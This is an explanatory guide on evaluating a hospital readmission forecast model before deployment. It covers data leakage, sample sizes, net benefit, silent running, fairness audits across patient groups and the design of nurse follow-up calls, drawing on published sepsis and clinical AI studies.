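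Epic's sepsis model is a better-known example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, while independent studies with 922,754 patients gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The most influential of these studies, from the University of Michigan in 2021, found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its flags were correct.

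According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. In a later study, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from signs that doctors were already treating the patient.

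Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses boosted decision trees instead of regression and a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and it is trained on each hospital's own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were realistic this time. The new version did better than the old one at every site.

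The four sites still couldn't have shared a threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to act on scores of 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed to act only on scores of 37 or more. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Every hospital will receive the same trained version of Curiosity, as with the first sepsis model. If Curiosity ranks a hospital's patients poorly, recalibration won't fix the ranking, and the hospital would need to fine-tune the model or choose another one.

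Epic's figures have sometimes been close to independent results. In the same meta-analysis, its conventional readmission model had a pooled AUROC of 0.70 in independent studies, compared with the 0.73 that Epic reported. A hospital can't tell in advance whether a new forecast will perform as close to its reported figure.

### Setting up the retrospective test

Hospitals that can use Curiosity contribute to Cosmos, so many of the department's past patients are probably in the training data. If analysts request a forecast for someone the department discharged in 2024, the model may already have been trained on that patient's records from the 30 days after discharge. Its forecast could then be more accurate than it would be for a new patient.

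A fair test therefore uses only discharges after the last training record, and the hospital should ask Epic for that record's date. If the date is April 2025 and the department runs its test in spring 2027, it will have two years of suitable records, with 8,000 discharges and about 320 returns, instead of the planned three years and 480 returns. With 320 returns, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 60% is about 5 percentage points. Analysts can still run forecasts for the earlier year but should report them separately. A much higher AUROC before April 2025 would suggest that the model had memorised some records or that care had changed since then.

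The test should include every discharge that fits the intended-use statement, even if the software couldn't produce a forecast. Epic advises against relying on the new sepsis score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. When Wong and colleagues followed that advice, they excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from their results, although the hospital had no reliable early score for those patients. The department should count a patient without a forecast as missed, unless a nurse will actually review such patients.

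Testing a model on too broad a group of patients makes ranking them by risk look easier than it is. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAVEN, a generative model developed on the records of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. Its AUROC for prostate cancer within two years was 0.91, but the test included women, so much of the ranking could be done by sex alone. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test on men only, RAVEN still did better than simple models based on facts such as age and number of visits.

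The department also needs something simple to compare Curiosity with. This could be a rule that staff can apply without software, such as calling everyone who had another emergency visit in the past six months. Analysts could also fit an XGBoost model to the department's older records as a second comparison. If Curiosity does no better than the rule, the hospital has no reason to take on the extra work of governing it.

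The outcome definition can change the result as much as the choice of model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. With the same scores and patients, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. The department faces a similar choice about patients who return and stay overnight for "observation", which American hospitals bill as outpatient care. Its statement should specify whether such a stay counts as an admission. Dutta and colleagues checked their definitions by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records, a check that would take the department about a day.

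An old rule of thumb for sample size is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the number for each model and setting instead. Their example is a model that forecasts deterioration in patients with Covid-19. A test with 347 patients would be large enough to estimate the model's AUROC precisely, and so judge how well it ranks patients by risk. It would be too small to judge the predicted risks themselves, because estimating the calibration slope precisely would require 949 patients, of whom 408 would have the event.

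With 320 returns, the department can estimate the ratio of observed to forecast returns to within about 11%. If it fits the recalibration curve on the first year and checks it on the second, only 160 returns remain for the check, and the margin grows to about 16%. That margin is acceptable for deciding whether to phone a patient, but for a decision about surgery, the hospital should pool records with other hospitals or wait until it has more of its own.

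The department has already set two pass marks. The flags must miss no more than 60% of returns and number no more than 130 a quarter. The department should add two more pass marks before the analysts run any forecasts. Among patients with a recalibrated forecast between 5% and 15%, the observed rate of return should be within three percentage points of the average forecast. The model should also score higher than the earlier-visit rule on net benefit, a measure that weighs correct flags against false ones.

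### Faults that make a model look too good

Analysts can check whether entries made after the forecast have leaked into the test by running it twice, once with the record as it stands today and once with only the entries that staff had filed by the minute of discharge. If the AUROC is 0.83 in the first run and 0.76 in the second, the department should expect 0.76 in live use.

A harder problem is information that was available in time but only reflects what the doctor already suspected. If a worried doctor orders a scan, the order may raise the predicted risk without adding anything the doctor didn't know. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that their test of early diagnosis couldn't separate genuine prediction from the effect of investigations already under way. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 using only scores from before the first lactate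 test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Using only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no such difference, so the second version of the model depends much less on treatment than the first. The department can run a similar check by analysing patients who left without a scan separately.

Once a doctor has recorded diabetes, the code tends to reappear at visit after visit. A model can score well by repeating such codes, even if it can't predict new cases. Gao and colleagues measured this with an on-time ratio, which is the share of correctly flagged patients whom the model flagged no later than their first recorded diagnosis. When they trained RAVEN to give less weight to repeated codes, the ratio for heart attack nearly doubled, but accuracy across all events, new and repeated, tended to fall. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy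 would therefore have chosen the model that was worse at early warning.

In the abdominal pain test, the repetition comes from patients who attend often. Suppose five patients with chronic pancreatitis account for 12 of the 40 returns in a quarter. Almost any model would flag them, and the nurse probably knows them already. These returns are real and should stay in the main result, but the analysts should also report sensitivity for patients with no emergency visit in the previous year. If sensitivity is 60% overall but 35% for that group, the list mostly contains patients the department could have found without a model.

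*Administrative shortcuts.* Bedi, Fries and Shah, writing for Stanford HAI, recommend checking whether a model relies on administrative entries, such as discharge codes, instead of medical conditions. Curiosity's vocabulary includes billing codes for the level of service, which reflect a visit's complexity. A high level can indicate that a patient is sick, but a coder may assign it after the patient has gone home, and the hospital may change its billing practice next year. The hospital can test for this reliance by removing these tokens and running the forecasts again. If many patients drop off the list, the forecasts depend on these codes, and the department should ask Epic for a version without them.

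*Rare events.* Most flags for a rare outcome are false alarms, even if the model ranks patients well. About 0.15% of the cases in Gao and colleagues' five-year test led to pancreatic cancer. When they flagged the 1% with the highest risk, 0.86% of the flags were correct, so a clinic would investigate about 116 people to find one cancer. Choosing people at random would find cancer about one-sixth as often, but acting on the flags could still do more harm than good if the investigation is invasive. Bedi and colleagues want developers to report results for rare and common events separately, because an average over many outcomes can hide poor results on the rare ones.

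Hospitals code and record data differently, so a model may lose much of its input when it moves to a new one. Gao and colleagues tested RAVEN on Stanford records without retraining it. They could use only 25% of the rows, because Stanford coded many items differently and RAVEN had no tokens for others, such as vital signs. RAVEN still came close to the best locally trained model in predicting a new diagnosis of high blood pressure (AUROC 0.705 compared with 0.718), but it was well behind for pancreatic cancer (0.786 compared with 0.885). An Epic hospital should lose far fewer rows with Curiosity, but analysts should count the entries that fail to become tokens before they run any forecasts. A sudden gap in one type of test usually comes from a fault in the data feed, which IT staff can fix.

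### Deciding whether the call list is worthwhile

Suppose the department completes the test on its two years of recent discharges, with these average results per quarter. Of 1,000 patients, the model flags 101, of whom 24 return and need admission and 77 don't. The model misses the other 16 of the 40 returns. Sensitivity is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and positive predictive value is 24 out of 101, or about 24%. Both comfortably exceed the department's original pass marks.

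These figures don't show whether reaching 24 patients justifies 77 unnecessary calls. Net benefit puts the two on one scale, using the threshold to set the exchange rate. If the department calls patients at a risk of 10% but not below, it is accepting up to nine unnecessary calls for each patient who does return and need admission. An unnecessary call therefore costs one ninth as much as reaching such a patient is worth. The formula is

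net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false ones, N the number of patients and t the threshold. For the model this gives 24/1,000 − 77/1,000 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.0154. The table gives the result per 1,000 patients and assumes that the earlier-visit rule would flag 150 people, 22 of them correctly.

| Policy | Calls | Correct | Unnecessary | Net benefit per 1,000 |
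|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call patients with a forecast of 10% or more | 101 | 24 | 77 | 15.4 |
| Call patients with another emergency visit in the past six months | 150 | 22 | 128 | 7.8 |
| Call everyone | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | −66.7 |
| Call no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For every 1,000 discharges, the model's list is as useful as one containing only 15 patients, all of whom would return. The rule is half as useful as the model. Calling everyone is worse than calling no one, because the 960 unnecessary calls outweigh the 40 useful ones. With 8,000 discharges, the margin of error on the model's figure is about 3 per 1,000, so its advantage over the rule is unlikely to be luck. With a single quarter's records, the margin would be about 10 per 1,000, and the department couldn't be sure the model was better.

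The answer depends on how many unnecessary calls are acceptable to reach one patient, which clinicians and patients must judge. If they would accept 30, the matching threshold is about 3%, and calling everyone has a net benefit of 8 per 1,000. Staff who think the calls are that valuable should lower the threshold, provided the nurses have time for the longer list. Net benefit doesn't account for how many calls the nurses can make. It also credits every correct flag in full, whether or not the call helps the patient, so it can't show that the calls prevent admissions.

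A model can fail this test despite a good AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model offered a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight. If each alert led to treatment with a strong antibiotic, the hospital would need a higher threshold, at which the model would be of no use.

### Silent running

Dutta and colleagues, for example, tested a sepsis model by silent running from March to August 2024. The software calculated a sepsis score every 15 minutes for every adult in the hospital and stored the scores in the record without showing them to clinicians. The team had trained the model on the health system's patients from early 2023, so the test also covered a later period. It included 198,494 encounters, 5,832 of them with sepsis under the definition used in training.

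At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. But 21% of all encounters reached that threshold, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Because the scores were still hidden, the hospital could reconsider before anyone had to respond to an alert.

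Silent running can reveal faults that don't appear in old records. A laboratory might send results an hour late on Sundays, or the software might produce no forecast for a patient whose registration is incomplete. To trace such faults, the department needs to log when the clinician signed the discharge, when the forecast arrived and what data went into it.

Analysts should also rerun each week's forecasts from the stored records and compare the new list with the original. Some patients near the threshold will cross it by chance, and the department's repeatability standard allows for up to 30 per 1,000. If 60 per 1,000 cross it, something else is wrong. The live software may be missing data that reach the record later, in which case the retrospective test overstated the model's performance and analysts should repeat it without those data.

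Hiding the forecasts from staff also prevents them from changing the outcomes used to test the model. Wong and colleagues couldn't do this because their sites already relied on sepsis alerts. They warn that the alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. If the follow-up nurse sees the hidden list and phones a few people on it, the department can no longer tell what would have happened without the calls.

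The department planned to run the model silently for three months. Results will take at least four, because the last patient's 30 days end a month after the last forecast. Three months is long enough to find faults in timing and data, and to notice a large change in the number of flags, which averages 101 a quarter and would normally vary by chance between about 82 and 120. But it will yield only about 40 returns, too few to judge the model's accuracy. The team at Mass General Brigham could judge accuracy from its silent period because it had thousands of sepsis cases.

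If the retrospective test used only recent discharges and found no serious faults, three months of silent running should be enough. If the training data overlapped with most of the department's records, silent running becomes the main test of accuracy and should continue until at least 100 patients have returned and needed admission, which would take seven or eight months. A hospital should restart the period if Epic replaces the model partway through, because results from two versions can't simply be combined.

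### What to write down

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model. The checklist applies to the retrospective test, and most of it also applies to silent running. It is meant to let readers see exactly what the researchers did, so a poor test can still satisfy it if the report describes the test honestly.

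Several of its points bear directly on the abdominal pain test. Collins and colleagues define evaluation data as sharing no patients with the training data, and say that they should represent the people the hospital will use the model for. The department can't fully meet the first condition, because some patients it discharged after April 2025 will have earlier visits in the training data. It should say so, and explain that the model was not trained on the 30 days it was forecasting. Collins and colleagues also prefer a calibration plot with a smooth curve to a single number, and the checklist includes an explanation of the sample size. A hospital can use the same checklist to question a supplier. If Epic's evaluation of a forecast has no calibration plot, for example, the hospital should ask for one.

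DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, the early clinical evaluation of AI systems that support decisions, including their safety and how people use them. It becomes relevant in the pilot, when the nurse first sees the forecasts. The department will then need to report the model's accuracy, what the nurse did with each flag, including any the nurse overruled, and whether any patient was harmed. It should design the call log before the pilot starts, because nobody will be able to reconstruct the nurse's reasons three months later.

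## Auditing fairness between patient groups

A call list can work well for the department's patients on average and badly for some of them, and the published results for Curiosity don't rule this out. Waxler and colleagues did not examine performance or calibration within subpopulations and left both to future work. Nagarathnam and colleagues reported some results by age for the new version, whose AUROC for 30-day readmission was 0.718 for newborns, 0.854 for children aged 2 to 5 and 0.799 for adults. They divided children into six age bands but put everyone aged 18 or over in a single band, and they gave no results by race, sex or insurance. They say the model still needs validation in clinically meaningful subgroups before routine use.

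The hospital therefore has to compare the groups itself. Analysts can reuse the forecasts and outcomes from the retrospective test, so the calculations are quick. It is harder to decide which differences are unfair and what to do about them.

### Differences in similar models

Older patients tend to get the least accurate predictions. *EarlyDx* (2026) tested how well AI systems diagnose emergency patients who are later admitted to the hospital. Accuracy was roughly the same across race, sex and language, but the best system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.802 in the youngest patients to 0.718 in the oldest. The model in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, which predicts death in intensive care, had an AUROC of 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.853 for those aged 80 or over.

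*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) found the same pattern in its model, PRISM, whose AUROC fell from 0.928 in the youngest age band to 0.868 in the oldest. Some of this fall is probably because patients are harder to rank by risk when most of their group is seriously ill, and PRISM's AUROC tended to be lower in groups where the event was more common. But its average calibration error also rose, from 9.6 to 17.3 percentage points, and a higher event rate doesn't justify poor calibration. The department should check performance in its older patients first, because Curiosity's readmission result for adults combines 20-year-olds with 90-year-olds.

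An audit that compares only AUROC by race can miss differences in false positive rate, the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 models on chest X-rays from one hospital and found no significant racial difference in AUROC in any of them. At a shared threshold, however, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models. The difference remained in 88 models in comparisons of patients within the same hospital, age group and X-ray view.

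Other results are more reassuring. ETHOS's developers reported that its risk estimates remained reliable across demographic groups. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested a conventional readmission model on 62,285 cases and found AUROCs between 0.683 and 0.694 in every racial group. The model performed similarly across groups but not very well, missing between 37% and 41% of readmissions in each.

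Some important patient groups are clinical rather than demographic. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model that predicts death in hospital, built on data from 143,049 patients in the Toronto area. Its AUROC was 0.86 for patients with circulatory disease, 0.77 for those with tumours and 0.75 for a group mostly receiving palliative care. Emergency patients with abdominal pain include people with cancer, pregnant women and people with alcohol problems, and a forecast may work better for some of these groups than for others.

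### How forecasts become unfair

Patients with poor access to care have less information in their records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* reviews work by Juhn and colleagues, who found that models for predicting asthma had an error rate 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorest children and 24% of the others.

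Curiosity has a similar weakness. If a man has no entries for two years, his sequence contains four six-month tokens, whether he was healthy or couldn't afford a doctor. Care at health systems outside Cosmos is missing too. Waxler and colleagues argue that time tokens let the model learn from patterns of absent data. This may help on average, but the tokens don't show why the data are absent.

Simulated timelines for people with very full records are more likely to run out of tokens before day 30, and Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that discarding these timelines makes the rest less representative. The department should therefore also compare patients by how much care they use, for example those with no visits in the past year, one to three visits, and four or more.

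*Outcomes that record care.* The department's outcome is a return visit that ends in admission, so a patient who becomes just as ill but stays at home is counted as healthy. Suppose that in an uninsured group, one in five people who need admission never come back because they fear the bill. A patient with a 12% chance of needing admission then has a 9.6% chance of a recorded return, which is below the threshold. The analysts will find that the forecasts match the records perfectly. This is label bias, an error in what the recorded outcome measures, and testing against the same records will not reveal it.

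The best-known case of bias between patient groups is a hospital risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. According to *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores and fewer places in a programme of extra care. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that compared forecast costs with actual costs could easily have missed the bias.

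The department can check for the same fault by phoning a random sample of unflagged patients in each group a month after discharge and asking whether they got sicker and where they went for help. If uninsured patients often report serious illness but no return visit, the recorded outcome understates their need.

*Race and sex as inputs.* *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains when group membership improves a forecast. If patients with the same record have the same risk whatever their race, a race token doesn't improve a perfect model's forecasts. If their risk differs by race, perhaps because doctors diagnose one group later, a model without the token will overestimate the risk for one group and underestimate it for the other.

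*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, cites research that found at least thirteen clinical algorithms whose corrections for race had harmed patients. One formula estimated healthier kidney function for Black patients than for white patients with the same blood test result, which could delay specialist care for Black patients. A model trained on past records can learn a similar correction even if nobody chose to include it.

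Race data are also incomplete. Of the 191 million patients in the new Curiosity dataset, 25.8 million have no specified race, and the published counts use only the first race listed for each patient. To measure the race token's effect, analysts can change it, rerun the forecasts and count how many patients cross the 10% threshold. If the count is well above the 30 per 1,000 that the department allows for chance, race directly affects who gets a call. The analysts should then check whether the forecasts match observed returns better with or without the token.

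*Coding differences between hospitals.* Suppose one hospital records an overnight stay for abdominal pain as an admission and another records it as outpatient observation. If most patients from one ethnic group attend the second hospital, their records will contain fewer admissions for the same illness. Because the first Curiosity models have no token for a particular hospital, they may associate the difference with the patients' race or with other features that the group shares. Staff at a third hospital would then receive low admission forecasts for that group because of a billing practice elsewhere.

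### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a model with none of these faults can look unfair. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and every patient's true risk is either 20% or 5%. Group A has 200 patients at 20% and 800 at 5%. Group B has 50 at 20% and 950 at 5%. The model predicts every patient's risk correctly, and the department calls everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or above.

In group A, the 200 high-risk patients produce 40 returns and the other 800 also produce 40. The calls go to the high-risk patients and so cover 40 of the 80 returns. In group B, the 50 high-risk patients produce 10 returns and the other 950 produce 47.5, so the calls cover 10 of the 57.5 returns.

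| Measure | Group A | Group B | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk of patients given 20% | 20% | 20% | Staff act at a particular level of risk |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% | Each flag uses scarce staff time |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 17% | A missed patient loses valuable help |
| False positive rate | 17% | 4% | The action is risky, unpleasant or stigmatising |
| Share of patients flagged | 20% | 5% | The recorded outcome is known to hide need in one group |
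| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.57 | The hospital is comparing models |

Patients who will return are much less likely to get a call if they are in group B than if they are in group A. Group A patients who won't return are four times as likely as their group B counterparts to get an unnecessary call. Better forecasts can't remove these differences, because the forecasts are already exact.

Pfohl and colleagues explain that this conflict generally arises when an outcome is more common in one group than another. In that case, a model that fits each group well will be calibrated in both, but its sensitivity and false positive rates will usually differ between them. The researchers conclude that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness when the data reflect real differences in health, and they suggest weighting the patients to make the groups comparable. If analysts weight group B so that 20% of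 its patients are high-risk, as in group A, its sensitivity also becomes 50%, which means the different mix of risks explains the whole gap.

The gap may still be harmful. Group B may have fewer high-risk patients because its members are healthier, or because their illnesses were never recorded. The weighted comparison gives the same result in both cases, so the department still needs the phone survey or some other evidence about illness outside the records.

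Calibration in each group should come first for the calls, since the nurse acts at a particular level of risk. Sensitivity comes next, because a patient who is missed doesn't get a call that might have helped. Unnecessary calls do little harm, so the false positive rate matters less. It would matter much more for a list of patients suspected of opioid misuse, where a false flag could keep a patient from getting proper pain relief.

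### Should each group have its own threshold?

A lower threshold for group B would raise its sensitivity. To reach half of the patients in that group who return, the department would have to call another 375 patients, all with a 5% risk. Those calls would reach about 19 people who return, with 19 unnecessary calls for each, while 800 people in group A with the same risk would get no call. The department could instead equalise sensitivity by calling only 70 of group A's 200 high-risk patients, but then 130 high-risk patients would lose their call and nobody in group B would benefit.

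Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that treating equal forecasts equally is fair only if the forecasts measure need equally well in each group. This argument is strong when the recorded outcome misses illness in one group, as it does for the uninsured patients who stay at home. For them, a threshold of 8% on recorded returns would match a 10% chance of needing admission. Groups may also differ in how much a call helps. If people who live alone benefit twice as much from a call, calling them at a lower risk makes sense.

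Some of the objections to basing a threshold on race are practical. Such a threshold depends on a field that is blank for many patients, assigns people of mixed heritage to a group arbitrarily and needs legal review under section 1557. It also gives staff a reason to think of race as a medical fact, when the real cause of a difference between groups may be insurance or distance from the hospital.

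Recalibrating by group has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group on the raw forecasts. If a group's raw forecasts are consistently a quarter too low, a patient with a raw forecast of 7.5% has a true risk of 10% and should get a call. This is justified because patients with the same true risk then get the same treatment. The department should use one threshold on corrected forecasts and depart from it only when it has evidence that the predicted outcome understates a group's need or that the call benefits the group's members more. Where possible, it should base the exception on the cause, such as having no insurance, instead of on race.

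### Setting up the audit

The department should choose its groups before anyone sees the results and ask patients to help. Analysts tend to choose the fields that are easiest to extract, but a patient council, an interpreter or a worker at a local homeless shelter may know that people in temporary housing change phone numbers often, or that some patients avoid this hospital after a bad experience. *RISED* recommends adding insurance type to race, sex and age, because insurance affects how much care people use. For abdominal pain, the department could also include patients who need an interpreter, patients with cancer and people with no earlier visit on record.

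It then sets the tolerances. The readmission study allowed gaps between groups of up to 0.05 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in the share of readmissions missed, and its model passed both tests. The forecasts for groups A and B would fail both even though they are perfect, so a breach should lead to an investigation, and the analysts shouldn't adjust the model until they know the cause. The invented department might choose these limits.

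| Check in each group | Tolerance | First thing to examine if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Observed returns divided by forecast returns | 0.8 to 1.25 | Missing data, then the recalibration curve |
| Sensitivity | No more than 15 points below the overall figure | Whether a different mix of risks explains the gap |
| Patients without a forecast | No more than 2 points above the overall share | Registration data and unfinished timelines |
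| Flagged patients whom the nurse reaches | No more than 10 points below the overall share | Language, phone numbers and time of day |

The first check compares averages, so it can miss errors that cancel out. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a ratio of observed to expected events of 1.00 for Black, white, female and male patients. But the typical gap between forecast and observed risk was 1.5 percentage points for Black patients, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 in the other groups. A calibration curve for each large group would show whether such errors fall near the 10% threshold, where they change who gets a call.

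*Intersections.* A model may work for women and for older people but fail for older women. The department can't test every combination. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, with an average of only 8 of the test's 320 returns in each. If the department tested all 40 at the usual 5% significance level, about two would look different by chance. The intensive care researchers flagged five groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and they rightly call those results exploratory. The department should choose a few combinations for a stated reason. Women under 50 who need an interpreter would be a sensible choice, because questions about a possible pregnancy are easy to misunderstand.

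### When a group is too small

Suppose 12 patients in a group return and need admission, and the model flagged 7 of them. Its sensitivity for this group is 58%, close to the overall 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 81%. The true sensitivity could be much lower or much higher than for other patients.

Researchers often report a statistically nonsignificant difference between groups as evidence of fairness. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns of deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model caught 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients (interval 33% to 81%). The difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.07), and the researchers concluded that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". A 26-point gap with that much uncertainty is a reason to collect more data. The researchers also left out groups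 with fewer than 10 events, so nobody knows how well the model works for those children.

The department should allow three results for each check. A group passes if its whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the result is undecided, and the report to the committee should give the interval and the number of returns.

More data would settle some of the undecided cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 points, a group needs roughly 92 returns. If the group accounts for 4% of the department's returns, that takes about 14 years. Cosmos could supply enough returns much sooner. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* sampled 3,000 of 150,030 eligible patients. A group making up a tenth of that sample would have had about 12 returns. All 150,030 patients would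 have about 6,000 returns between them, so even a group making up 2% of patients would have more than 100. The hospital should ask Epic to run the test on all eligible patients and report the results by group.

A group may have good access to care in one city and poor access in another, so national results can't replace local knowledge. For a very small group, staff can read the records of every patient who returned to hospital without having been flagged. Reading twelve records takes an afternoon and may reveal a shared cause, such as a clinic whose test results never arrive. Until the uncertainty is resolved, the nurse can review all discharged patients in that group and decide whom to phone without relying on the forecast.

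### Choosing a remedy

If the audit finds a real problem, the right remedy depends on its cause, and every option has a cost.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate for the group | Risks that are consistently too high or too low | Accuracy in a small group, where the curve may fit chance patterns |
| Count a different outcome | An outcome that misses illness | Accuracy, or the link between the outcome and what a call can prevent |
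| Remove an input such as race | The direct influence of that input | Calibration, if the same record implies different risks in different groups |
| Restrict the use | Harm from poor forecasts | Access to the calls for the excluded group |
| Give the group extra help | Need that the forecasts don't capture | The nurse's time for other patients |

Recalibration is the natural choice when a model's predicted risks for a large group are consistently too high or too low. It wouldn't help a group whose patients the model ranks badly by risk. In the intensive care study, the average calibration gap was 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients of other or unknown race, and the researchers marked both groups for recalibration before use.

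The department could also change the outcome to any urgent visit, including one to a walk-in clinic, which would count some people who avoid hospital. But the model learned from recorded care, so its timelines can't include illness that never led to recorded care. Changing the outcome would also require a new file and a new test.

Removing the race token from the input stops the model from giving different forecasts for two records that differ only in race. The rest of the record may still carry much of the same information, so the hospital should remove the token only if the forecasts stay calibrated in each group without it.

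Suppliers often propose training on more varied data. Tan and Shen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive care records from two American datasets. Adding data from other hospitals or departments sometimes improved results for a group and sometimes made them worse, because the new patients differed from the ones the model would serve. Many intuitive ways of choosing which data to add were unreliable. Combining added data with recalibration worked best. If Epic says that a larger training set has fixed a problem, the hospital should repeat the audit before accepting the claim.

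When a group is too small for the audit to establish how well the forecasts work for it, the best response is often to offer everyone in it extra help. For example, if 40 of the 1,000 patients each quarter need an interpreter, the department can phone all 40, which adds about three calls a week. This costs less than a long statistical investigation and reaches people whose need for help never appears in the records. A group of 400 would require more calls than the nurse can make.

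For the calls, excluding a patient group from the model's use should be a last resort, because patients removed from the list lose the chance of help. Exclusion is more suitable when a forecast could lead to harm, such as from an invasive test. If the department does exclude a group, it should offer those patients another way to get a call, such as a request from the doctor at discharge.

### Who receives the call

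Follow-up can be unequal even when the model flags patients equally well in each group. Suppose the model flags 60% of returning English speakers and 60% of returning patients who need an interpreter. If the nurse reaches 90% of the flagged English speakers but only 50% of the flagged patients who need an interpreter, the calls reach 54% of all returning English speakers and 30% of all returning patients who need an interpreter. An audit of the forecasts would show no difference between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues make the general point that fairness depends on how a policy that uses the model affects people's outcomes, not on the model alone.

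The call log should record the patient's language, how many times the nurse tried, who answered, what the nurse offered and whether the patient received it. An earlier appointment is of little use to someone who can't take time off work or has no transport. The nurse reads the record before phoning and may decide a call is unnecessary, so the department should compare how often this happens in each group. If nurses skip more of the patients with a history of drug use, for example, the cause may be good clinical judgement or prejudice, so a colleague should read a sample of the records to find out.

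The pilot will produce only about 100 flags, too few for precise comparisons between patient groups. But the chief nurse can review every flagged patient whom nobody reached, and regular audits after launch can add more data. If seven of the ten patients who need an interpreter never answered, the department can book an interpreter for the calls and try again in the evening without first running a significance test.

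## Designing alerts and displays that staff can act on

A flagged patient benefits only if a nurse sees the forecast, has time to phone and gets an answer. Before anyone designs a screen, the department should therefore find out who makes each decision, when they make it, what information they have and what they can do in response.

Hospitals often build an alert without first mapping the process it is meant to change. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who use, approve or build pop-up alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A doctor who helps design the alerts said the person who requested one usually isn't there when the team discusses it, so the team has to work out what problem it should solve. The doctor also said nobody draws a process map. Another said people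 always pick a computer solution because changing how staff work is harder.

### From discharge to phone call

For the abdominal pain calls, the map could look like this.

| Step | Who acts | Information available | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to discharge | Emergency doctor | Examination, test results and history, but no forecast | Send the patient home, keep the patient in, or request a call |
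| Departure | Discharge nurse or clerk | Contact details and preferred language | Confirm a phone number and a good time to ring |
| Next morning | Follow-up nurse | Call list, full record and any late results | Phone, skip the call with a reason, or consult a doctor |
| Phone call | Follow-up nurse | What the patient reports | Give advice, bring an appointment forward, or ask the patient to come back |
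| No answer | Follow-up nurse | Log of earlier attempts | Try again in the evening, book an interpreter, or close the case |

The map shows that the clerk must confirm the phone number of every patient with abdominal pain before they leave, because the software may take an hour after discharge to produce a forecast. Fruhan and Bills (2022), in *Association of a Callback Program With Emergency Department Revisit Rates*, studied automated follow-up calls at a large county emergency department in an American city. Of 10,948 eligible visits, 26% had no usable phone number on record.

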